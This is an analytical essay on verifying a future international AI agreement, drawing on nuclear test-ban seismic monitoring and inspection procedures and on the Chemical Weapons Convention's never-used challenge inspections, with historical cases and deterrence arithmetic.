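An operator can delete a model's training records long before inspectors arrive and leave behind records of innocent work. Baker and colleagues describe a way to test such records. The operator hands over the code, data and saved versions of the model it says it trained, and a computer that both sides trust repeats part of the training. If the results match, the claimed work probably took place. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool this check, and to estimate from a site's power use how much computing it did.

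The second problem is severe at a large site. In a month at half speed, 70,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, 90 times the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement discussed earlier. If the host accounted for 95% of that computing, the remaining 5% would be enough for four forbidden training runs. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for the site's computing to within about 1%. They are unlikely to manage this at an undeclared facility, which would have no trusted meters.

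Interviews need no equipment, and employees may remember what an operator has deleted. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. An inspector could at least ask several engineers separately what the machines were for and compare their answers with the electricity bills.

Baker and colleagues also say that many verification technologies still have to be built or tested against determined opponents, and they recommend pilot programs. A mock inspection of a data center would be a cheap first pilot. A cloud company could put AI servers in some halls and not in others, then invite inspection teams without telling them which are which. Some of the other halls should hold equipment that resembles AI servers, such as a weather bureau's supercomputer. The company's staff should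 be allowed to refuse requests and should get a bonus if they fool the inspectors. Since each trial would need one building for a few days, organizers could run enough trials to estimate how often inspectors miss violations. Confirming a false accusation rate below 0.5% would take longer, because inspectors would have to check about 600 compliant halls without a single false accusation.

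## Nuclear test bans: seismic alarms backed by inspections

The system for checking a ban on nuclear tests is the closest existing design to two-stage verification of an AI agreement. Seismometers thousands of kilometers away can record the vibrations from an underground nuclear explosion. Small earthquakes produce similar vibrations, so a sensor network will flag some events that nobody can explain from the recordings alone. Inspectors would then search the site for traces of an explosion, such as radioactive gas. Governments began negotiating over this design in 1958 and wrote a full procedure into a treaty in 1996, but they have never carried out an inspection under it.

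### Seven inspections or three

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the American, British and Soviet leaders sponsored the meeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the scientists' main estimate that each year, between 20 and 100 earthquakes on the continents would look the same on a seismometer as an underground explosion of about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

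American underground tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, so American officials raised the estimate of how many earthquakes would go unidentified. By mid-1962, an American research program called VELA had improved detection enough to lower the estimate again, and the United States began to ask for fewer inspections. Most of the positions in the table come from a chronology in Time magazine and an account from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

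| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Part of the remaining gap came from a misunderstanding. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. President Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore thought he was accepting an American figure, but the United States then asked for more.

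Seven and three were both political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. As Daley points out, neither number came from a seismologist's calculation. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history, notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that better seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

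A hypothetical example shows why both positions were defensible. Suppose sensors recorded 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose events at random and recognized every test they visited. Seven inspections would have a 55% chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 28% chance. By the deterrence formula given earlier, three inspections would be enough to deter cheating if the penalty were four times the gain. If the penalty only equaled the gain, the United States would need seven.

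Inspectors could have used location to choose which events to inspect, because Soviet earthquakes cluster. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that 38% of them occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, both small and remote areas. On those figures, only about 14 of the 50 events would lie elsewhere, and seven inspections could cover half of those 14. In a letter to Khrushchev, published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy objected to limiting inspections to earthquake zones because an unexplained tremor in a region that rarely has earthquakes would be highly suspicious.

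The two governments never agreed on an arrangement that used this pattern. Wiesner wrote that the United States had several times offered to take it into account when allocating inspections, but that neither side had then made a specific proposal. Visits concentrated on distant islands might have worried Soviet security officials less than visits that could take place anywhere in the country.

### The fear of spies and the treaty of 1963

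When the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, it said the West wanted them only to send in "NATO spies". The fear had some basis, since Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory eighteen months earlier, wrecking a summit in Paris. Kennedy assured Khrushchev that he would keep inspections separate from other intelligence gathering. But inspectors traveling through a closed country would learn things even without being told to, and Khrushchev couldn't verify a promise about how Americans would use what they learned.

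The governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, excluding underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. It also allowed both sides to continue testing underground. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, recounts that the two countries signed a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in 1974, and that each then conducted about 300 more tests before the limit entered into force in 1990.

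An AI agreement could make the same bargain by restricting only data centers that satellites can find. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate, but developers could lawfully move their work to smaller sites.

### How the 1996 treaty would order an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Any member can request an inspection, but the request may rest only on data from the treaty's own sensors, technical information from national technical means such as satellites, or both. Reports from human sources don't qualify, so a state that learned of a test from a defector would still need technical evidence, such as a seismic record or a satellite image.

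The treaty encourages, but does not require, a state to ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. The other state then has 48 hours to reply. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) finds that this clarification procedure has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections, although it would be the cheapest way to clear up a false alarm.

Once a state requests an inspection, every step has a deadline.

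| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The organization's head informs the suspected state | 6 hours after the request |
| All other members receive the request | 24 hours after the request |
| The suspected state replies with an explanation | 72 hours after the organization asks for one |
| The Executive Council votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the request |
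| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or 130 with an extension |

The Executive Council has 51 members, and an inspection needs 30 votes in favor. The requesting state and the suspected state can join the discussion but can't vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 governments could block an inspection by abstaining. The trigger threshold is therefore the strength of suspicion needed to convince the thirtieth most willing member.

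An inspection needs the council's approval to begin, but after the progress report it continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. A suspected state that lost the first vote therefore needs a majority of the council to end the inspection. Extending the inspection or using more intrusive methods such as drilling requires a further 26-vote approval.

Inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometers, and no two points in the area may be more than 50 kilometers apart. The requesting state therefore has to know roughly where the event took place. A government that suspected a test somewhere in western China could not make a valid request.

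If the council refuses or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the council. A request that is merely mistaken carries no penalty, which is sensible when most flags will be false alarms.

### Sensors without inspectors

The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts that anyone could verify it. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT,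 Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

The sensors work anyway because they need only money and the consent of the states that host them. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They detect vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. But inspectors need a legal right to enter a country that may not want them, which only a treaty in force can give. The organization has therefore held only the practice inspections described earlier.

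### The tremor of August 1997

On August 16, 1997, a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Russia, which had signed the test ban 11 months earlier, denied the charge and demanded an apology.

Seismologists had good evidence against the charge almost at once. According to Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, a prototype of the treaty's data center automatically located the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 100 kilometers from the test site, where the water is about 400 meters deep. Nobody could have prepared a nuclear test there without a large and visible drilling operation.

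| Time after the tremor | What happened |
|---|---|
| About an hour | The data center located it automatically |
| A few days | Analysts confirmed a location under the sea |
| 12 days | The Washington Times reported suspicions of a Russian nuclear test |
| About two weeks | American spokesmen referred to an event with "explosive characteristics" |
| Five to six weeks | American officials still called it "unresolved" |
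| More than two months | The American government ruled out a nuclear test |

Researchers could check the recordings in several independent ways. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compressional waves, followed by slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a past explosion at the test site, which put the tremor about 80 kilometers farther from the station than that explosion. The tremor's compressional waves were also weak compared with its shear waves, as they usually are in earthquakes. An aftershock followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but those from a small nuclear test would be too weak to detect. Researchers made these checks without the nearest treaty station, in northern Norway, which was out of service that day.

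Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, wrote that his team confirmed the location "very quickly" and "beyond doubt", though it couldn't determine the depth. A panel of experts that advised the CIA was more cautious than Richards and Kim. It concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but left open whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion, a difference that didn't matter under the treaty.

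The government took so long partly because of a coincidence. The same panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had probably conducted weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. Activity at the site and a tremor nearby looked like two signs of one test, but they had separate causes. Analysts would make the same mistake with AI if they saw secretive construction in one valley and a large delivery of chips to the same province, and assumed the chips had gone to the building. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is valid only if both signs concern the same site. In 1997, analysts could have separated the two signs using the tremor's location, which was available within an hour.

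Richards and Kim blame the handling of the evidence more than the sensors. On September 25, two days after President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate, officials withdrew permission for the data center's director to present the recordings at a conference. The administration had no clear way to get seismologists' advice to the people making public statements, so a better network wouldn't have helped. Opponents of the treaty then cited the confusion as evidence that a ban could not be verified.

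The location of a seismic event doesn't always show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. On September 12, 1997, a magnitude 4 earthquake struck directly beneath the American test site in Nevada. Had it struck beneath the Russian site, investigators would have had to rely on the shape of the seismic waves, and probably on an on-site inspection.

### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that an American official put the magnitude at 2.75, and that China called the charge "completely groundless". The test ban organization first said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it added that the sensors had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the morning of the alleged test.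 The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organization said it could not assess their cause with confidence from its data alone.

SWP takes the accusation seriously. It reports an American estimate of 10 tons and suggests that China muffled a larger explosion by setting it off in an underground cavern, a method called decoupling. In hard rock, this can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so the actual yield would be 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that an explosion that large was probably nuclear, and that the second signal could have come from the cavern collapsing.

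The argument about size is partly circular, because the large figure appears only if one assumes that China was hiding something. The collapse theory is also hard to reconcile with the published locations. The organization's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, whereas a cavern left by the first event would collapse in the same place. Locations for such weak signals are uncertain, so the events may have been much closer together. But *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that both points are more than 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site. If the treaty were in force, a country requesting an inspection would have to choose between the two points, since one search area couldn't include both.

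Other evidence is no more decisive. NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion, but said that an earthquake recorded by only one good station can show the same pattern. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, a Washington research center, found no sign of a test that day.

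More sensitive analysis can also produce more false alarms. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of data from the region by searching for signals that resembled past events. The organization's regular bulletin listed one event for those days. Kitov's method found 30, and 20 of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Analysts haven't confirmed these automatic detections. Still, a network sensitive enough to detect a 10-ton explosion would also flag a great many quarry blasts, so a much smaller share of its flags would be real tests.

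The United States has made similar accusations against Russia. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, October 2026) said that nobody had independently confirmed the charges against either country. Inspectors who reached the right place within days could have looked for radioactive gas, but more than six years later it would have decayed. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, therefore considers the dispute hard to resolve in either government's favor.

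The unresolved suspicion matters because President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China says the accusation was invented to justify this. Visits to test sites could reduce the suspicion without waiting for the treaty. The Biden administration invited observers from the other major nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

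A nuclear explosion happens at one moment, in one place, and sends out a physical signal that no government can stop once it is sent. The test ban relies on all of these features. Sensors time the signal, analysts calculate where it came from, and inspectors search a small area around that point. A forbidden AI training run, however, may last for months and be spread over several sites. It draws the same power and gives off the same heat as permitted work on the same chips. Remote monitoring can therefore identify a building to inspect, but it cannot show whether the work inside is forbidden.

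However, analysts who are unsure about a data center can photograph it again a week later, in winter, or with a better camera, whereas seismic stations could record the 2020 tremors only as they happened.

The test ban's most useful feature for an AI agreement to copy is probably its shared data. Every member can examine the same recordings, so a council member doesn't have to rely on American or Russian claims. In 1997 seismologists outside government could correct a false alarm, and in 2026 they could show how weak the public evidence was. An AI agreement could create a similar shared archive of satellite images, power data and chip sales. Without one, states voting on an inspection would be judging intelligence that the requesting state had selected.

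States can also calibrate sensors together before they need them. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on September 30, 2026, to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. For AI, the equivalent would be the trial suggested earlier, with both sides testing detectors on an ordinary industrial region.

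Other parts of the procedure would need changing for AI. Limiting requests to technical evidence makes sense when that evidence is good, but here it would exclude whistleblowers, whose reports are among the few signs that don't share the weaknesses of satellite images. The six days allowed for inspectors to arrive would also be dangerous, because a violator working around the clock could empty most of the building by the river in that time, whereas an underground cavity can't be moved.

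Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the test ban's sensor network has no known major failures. That record is encouraging for large explosions, but it can't include small tests that nobody detected. Baker recommends that states build an incomplete verification system for AI early, with legal powers that let them close the gaps quickly when the political will appears. The test ban followed only half of this advice, because its members built the sensors decades ago but made the power to inspect depend on ratification by every one of 44 governments. An AI agreement could instead let inspections begin as soon as the few states with most of the world's AI chips had ratified it.

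## Chemical weapons: the inspection right no state has used

Unlike the nuclear test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives each of its 193 members the right to demand an inspection of any suspected site under another member's control, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, considers this right the most significant part of the treaty. Governments have repeatedly accused one another of serious violations since the convention took effect in April 1997, but as far as public records show, none has used this right.

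### How a challenge inspection would work

A state that suspects another of a violation can start by questioning it, either directly or through the Executive Council, the 41-member body that supervises the treaty. The suspected state then has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have experts examine the evidence, and the complaint can eventually reach a special conference of all members.

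Members disagree about whether these steps are compulsory. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that China, Iran and Russia have said a state must exhaust them before it requests an inspection, while the European Union considers them optional. The EU has the better argument, because Article IX says only that states "should, whenever possible" seek clarification first, and negotiators chose that wording over an earlier draft that said "shall". Even so, experts at the 2002 workshop that Tucker recorded thought many governments would take a request without prior private talks as a "slap in the face". But asking first gives a violator time to hide evidence.

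The requesting state sends its request to the council and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The request names the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the type and size of the site and the suspected breach, and it must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which preserves some surprise. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a deadline for almost every step.

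| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| The Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection | Up to 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after inspectors arrive |
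| The inspected state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after inspectors arrive |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to their headquarters |
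| Inspectors submit a final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Even with the shortest notice, the inspected state can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns where they want to go. At most declared sites, it must bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of up to three hours. The slowest schedule therefore applies to undeclared facilities, where surprise matters most.

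Much of the delay is for negotiating the boundary. Greengarden expected that Syria would respond to a request by offering a much smaller area, but the annex requires any alternative to contain the whole requested area. The inspected state can propose a larger area, which Tucker notes would keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings in the first days and create more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's boundary stands.

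Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can watch the exits and inspect departing trucks, though the inspected state can limit how closely. They can't search people or private cars. Before they arrive, the inspected state has to keep its own log of departing vehicles. According to Tucker, the OPCW regards this log as "utterly lacking in credibility".

Under these rules, the building by the river would have no outside observers at its gates for about 48 hours. In that time, the 25 pairs of workers in the earlier example could remove 2,400 of the 8,750 servers. Inspectors would still find more than 50,000 chips, even if they had to wait another three days to go inside. For an AI agreement, how soon inspectors reach the site may matter more than how soon they can enter the building.

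Inside, the two sides negotiate access room by room. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit what inspectors test samples for. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. Covering a computer rarely matters much at a chemical plant, but an AI agreement couldn't copy this list unchanged because the computers at a data center are the evidence.

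### The approval rule and how it arose

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless at least three quarters of all the council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes. The requesting and inspected states can't take part, but their seats still count toward the total, as do those of members who abstain or are absent. Each of these seats in effect counts in favor of the inspection, and eleven of them are enough to prevent a block. In the test ban's council, an abstention counts against an inspection. The convention's rule lets the requesting state decide almost alone how strong a suspicion should trigger an inspection, because it has to persuade hardly anyone else.

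This unusual rule grew out of an American demand. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that called for inspections "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but in August 1987 it accepted challenge inspections that a state could not refuse. Western governments then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors at their own military laboratories. The United States retreated, as it had over missile inspections, and by 1991 it was proposing that inspected states be allowed to restrict access. Some of the methods for doing this came from the British practice inspections described earlier.

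The final 1992 text was a compromise between the two American positions. It kept the right to request an inspection anywhere and left almost no way to block one, but it gave the inspected state several days to prepare and a say in what inspectors would see.

### Accusations without a request

In July 2025, the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal procedure, since 1997. No challenge inspection has been reported since the update.

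As early as 2000, the United States said that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of them. Iran denied this, and the United States never requested an inspection. Cuba accused the United States of breaching the convention at Guantanamo Bay but did not request one either. In January 2002 John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, said that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to settle such doubts, but no request followed.

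Syria is the hardest case to explain. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. Within a year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. But reports of new attacks, many of them with chlorine, continued. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's Director-General at the time, recalled that a member state should normally have invoked the challenge procedure, but none was willing to. He had no power to invoke it himself.

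In 2014 he created a Fact-Finding Mission instead. It needed Syria's cooperation to enter the country, and it could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. While the team was traveling to a site that May, a roadside bomb destroyed one of its armored vehicles and attackers ambushed the team. The mission then moved to neighboring countries, where it interviewed victims and medical staff. It examined more than 70 allegations and established that chemical weapons had been used in 20.

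The most detailed argument for a challenge inspection followed the chlorine attack on Douma on April 7, 2018, which killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at the Barzah research center near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection of Barzah instead, since they evidently knew which buildings they suspected. OPCW inspectors had visited the center twice in 2017, under a special decision of the council, and found nothing wrong. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, and the inspectors hadn't seen every area. A challenge inspection would have cut the notice to days, put observers at the exits and, if Syria agreed, let an American observer attend.

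Greengarden is persuasive about the warning time, but less so about what inspectors could have proved. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so finding cylinders of it at Barzah would have shown a violation only if inspectors could link them to the attacks. Syria had also postponed the first visit on security grounds and could have done the same again. The danger was sometimes real, and Verdict reported that the fact-finding team had to wait in Damascus that April after someone shot at the United Nations security staff who had gone ahead to Douma.

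Later discoveries strengthen the case for requesting an inspection. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access to sites Assad had never declared. OPCW (2026) describes visits in November 2025 and January 2026 to eight undeclared locations possibly linked to the old weapons program. A sample inspectors took at one of them in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent.

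According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the new authorities amended the country's declaration in June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's government had left out. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported in September that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Assad's government was therefore hiding sites during the years when nobody requested an inspection. It is less clear how many of those sites foreign governments could have named at the time.

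In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used the nerve agent Novichok to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Britain blamed the Russian government. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the executive council of the OPCW* says that Russian agents carried the poison in a perfume bottle and discarded it in a residential street, where it later harmed a British woman. OPCW experts who went to Salisbury independently confirmed the use of Novichok, but Britain didn't request an inspection in Russia. It would have had to name a site there, and staff at a laboratory that had made such a small amount of poison could have cleaned up long before inspectors got inside.

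The most recent accusations concern the war in Ukraine. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says Ukraine had counted nearly 11,000 uses of chemical weapons by Russian forces as of September 2025. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW examined samples and other evidence and confirmed in three reports that someone had used riot control agents such as tear gas against Ukrainian positions. The convention bans these agents as a method of warfare.

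Russia makes similar charges against Ukraine. *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), a November article in the newspaper Izvestia, says that Moscow expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, also lists allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. No challenge inspection has taken place in any of these disputes.

### Protection by a powerful ally

Russia couldn't have blocked a challenge inspection in Syria without 30 other votes, though many accounts attribute Syria's impunity to Russia's backing of Assad throughout the war. Greengarden counted 12 council members that were likely to support a request in 2018, one more than needed to prevent a block. Russia now has no vote, having failed for the third time in a row to win a council seat, while Ukraine won one for 2026 to 2028 (Ukrinform, *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council, Russia fails again*). If other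 states had held back for fear of losing the vote, they should be more willing to request an inspection by now.

An ally has more power after an inspection. Eleven seats on the council are enough to get inspectors in, but acting on their findings is a matter of substance, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. Russia can also veto punishment by the UN Security Council. In 2015 it voted for a joint UN and OPCW body to identify who was behind the chemical attacks in Syria. Russia entered the war soon afterward, and at the end of 2017, after the body had blamed Syrian forces for three attacks, it vetoed an extension of the body's mandate.

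Uzumcu also describes how Russia spread false and sometimes contradictory accounts of the incidents, questioned the impartiality of OPCW staff, and lobbied other members for support. A government that expected similar treatment might have doubted that requesting an inspection was worth the trouble.

Still, many members were prepared to defy Russia publicly on other matters. In June 2018, without a UN resolution, they gave the OPCW the power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. Yet none of them requested an inspection. Russian protection made a request less useful, but something else must also have discouraged governments from making one.

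### The fear of finding nothing

One likely reason no state has used this right is that an inspection might have cleared a guilty state. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of any building that held chemical munitions, because refusing access would harm it less than being caught. They expected even a successful inspection to find only a "whiff of cordite", meaning suspicious discrepancies rather than weapons.

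Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is in violation, but inspectors who arrive after five days of preparation would recognize only 30% of violations there. If they find nothing, the government should still be about 74% sure. But the suspected state will present this result as an acquittal, and other governments may accept it. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official whom Greengarden quotes, warned that a fruitless OPCW mission to Syria would help Russia discredit the organization.

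Two clean inspections of the Barzah center in 2017 didn't reassure the United States, which bombed it five months after the second. But they made the bombing harder to justify, and Greengarden himself cites them when he questions the choice of target. He answers the worry that an inspection might find nothing by noting that the convention doesn't limit repeat requests. That is legally correct, but each inspection that found nothing would make the next request look more like harassment.

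This fear is more reasonable when the evidence disappears quickly. Chlorine disperses, and people can drive cylinders away. Nerve agents and mustard gas can leave traces for years. A forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it, and the positive Syrian sample of August 2025 came at least eight months after Assad's government lost power. The risk that evidence would be moved therefore better explains why no state requested an inspection over Barzah or Salisbury than why none requested one at a plant that had made sarin in bulk.

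### Intelligence sources and retaliation

A request has to include the information behind the suspicion, and that can expose a spy or reveal what a satellite can see. Tucker suggested that this was one reason the United States never followed up its accusations against Iran. That is plausible, because the public had seen little of the evidence. Participants in his workshop thought a state could limit the damage by keeping the written request vague and having its observer pass details to the inspectors in confidence. But the inspected state can refuse the observer, and inspectors without details may search the wrong buildings.

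Greengarden thinks this problem hardly arose in Syria, because thousands of phone videos already showed the attacks. But a video of victims in Douma couldn't show what was inside a laboratory in Barzah. The missile strikes are better evidence for his conclusion. The allies revealed that they had identified three sites when they bombed them, though not how they had identified them. An inspection request would also have had to include some of their reasons, so it would have revealed a little more.

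Retaliation is also easy under the convention, because an inspected state can immediately request an inspection in return. Greengarden expects the council would block a baseless Syrian request as frivolous, but opponents would have needed 31 votes, the same threshold that made an American request so hard to stop. He also suggests that several states make the original request together so that no single state becomes the target, but with no inspection quota, Syria could have requested inspections of all of them.

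This prospect is unpleasant for countries with secret military laboratories. It is unlikely to have been decisive for the three governments that bombed Syria, since they had already accepted the risk of armed retaliation. Britain had also concluded from its own trials that it could give inspectors some access to any building. And retaliation in kind can't explain why members without such laboratories have never requested an inspection. Those members have little to fear from inspectors, but they lack the satellites and informants needed to identify a suspicious site. The governments that have these sources are mostly those with the most to hide from inspectors.

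An AI agreement would face the same difficulty more severely, because the United States and China have the best intelligence and the most sensitive data centers. The shared archive of satellite images and chip records suggested earlier would let other members make informed requests for inspection.

### Easier alternatives

In several cases a government could get much of what it wanted without a challenge inspection. After Salisbury, Britain had victims and samples on its own territory. Ukraine has samples and spent munitions from the front. Each could invite the OPCW to examine them without naming a site in Russia or negotiating access with Russian officials. The 2025 update lists special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It also says that the drafters of the challenge procedure had a different security and political environment in mind.

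States also use the convention's milder procedures, such as requests for clarification, in which they demand an explanation but not an inspection. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France submitted a joint request of this kind through the council on March 5, 2026, and wrote to the council about it again in May.

Easier alternatives explain well why no state requested a challenge inspection over Salisbury or Ukraine. In Syria, the reluctance came first. Uzumcu created the Fact-Finding Mission, the first alternative, because no member would request a challenge inspection, so the mission couldn't have caused that reluctance. The mission, regular visits to Barzah and a team that questioned Syria's declaration then gave members less reason to reconsider.

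None of the substitutes for challenge inspections could search a hidden factory against the government's will. Most of them investigated the use of chemical weapons, which leaves victims and residues outside the attacker's control. Inspectors reached Assad's undeclared sites only after he had fallen. A forbidden AI training run is more like a hidden factory than an attack, because it leaves nothing to sample in another country. States that suspected such a run would have few of the alternatives that made challenge inspections seem unnecessary.

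Poor preparation explains much less. By May 2025, 51 members hadn't designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 hadn't told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. Tucker's workshop noted that the OPCW owned no aircraft and had no separate fund for challenge inspections. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion article from November 2026, says Washington is behind on its dues. Any of this could delay an inspection, but the OPCW says it is ready to conduct one, and no government has publicly given a lack of readiness as its reason for not requesting one.

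States probably avoid requesting an inspection partly because no state has done so before. Tucker warned that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof other states would expect. The first government to make a request would attract intense attention and set a precedent. If the inspection went well, all members would gain a more credible procedure, but that government would bear most of the burden. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

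No single explanation fits every case. States may have held back on Iran because their evidence came from secret sources, and on Salisbury and Ukraine because they had easier alternatives. In Syria, the most likely obstacle was the risk of an inconclusive report that Russia would then use against the OPCW. In every case, the governments with enough information to request an inspection had another option that looked less risky to them, even if that option was to do nothing.

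### Whether the right deters anyone

Syria's government kept undeclared sites and used chemical weapons after joining the convention, yet no state used its right to request an inspection. This contradicts the more favorable explanation that states have not needed to request inspections because the threat of one deters violations.

The deterrence condition given earlier suggests why the threat of inspection might have seemed weak. An undeclared site would be exposed only if another state requested an inspection and the inspectors then recognized the violation. If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance of both happening has to exceed 20% to deter a violator. If inspectors would recognize half of all violations, the violator has to believe that the chance of a request is above 40%. After almost three decades without a request, few governments would estimate the chance that high.

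The right may still have deterred other states, but the lack of requests can't show whether it did. That lack is about equally likely whether fear of inspection prevented every violation or no government ever dared to ask. The unanswered accusations are more informative, because they show that credible suspicion doesn't reliably lead to a request.

Violators' own records would be much better evidence. SNHR says the recent work in Syria uncovered extensive documents about the weapons program. If these documents show that officials moved stocks or abandoned a plant because they feared a challenge inspection, the right had some effect even there. If officials planned for air strikes and defectors but never mentioned challenge inspections, that would suggest the right had no effect. Records from Washington, London and Paris could show how close those governments came to requesting an inspection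 and what stopped them.

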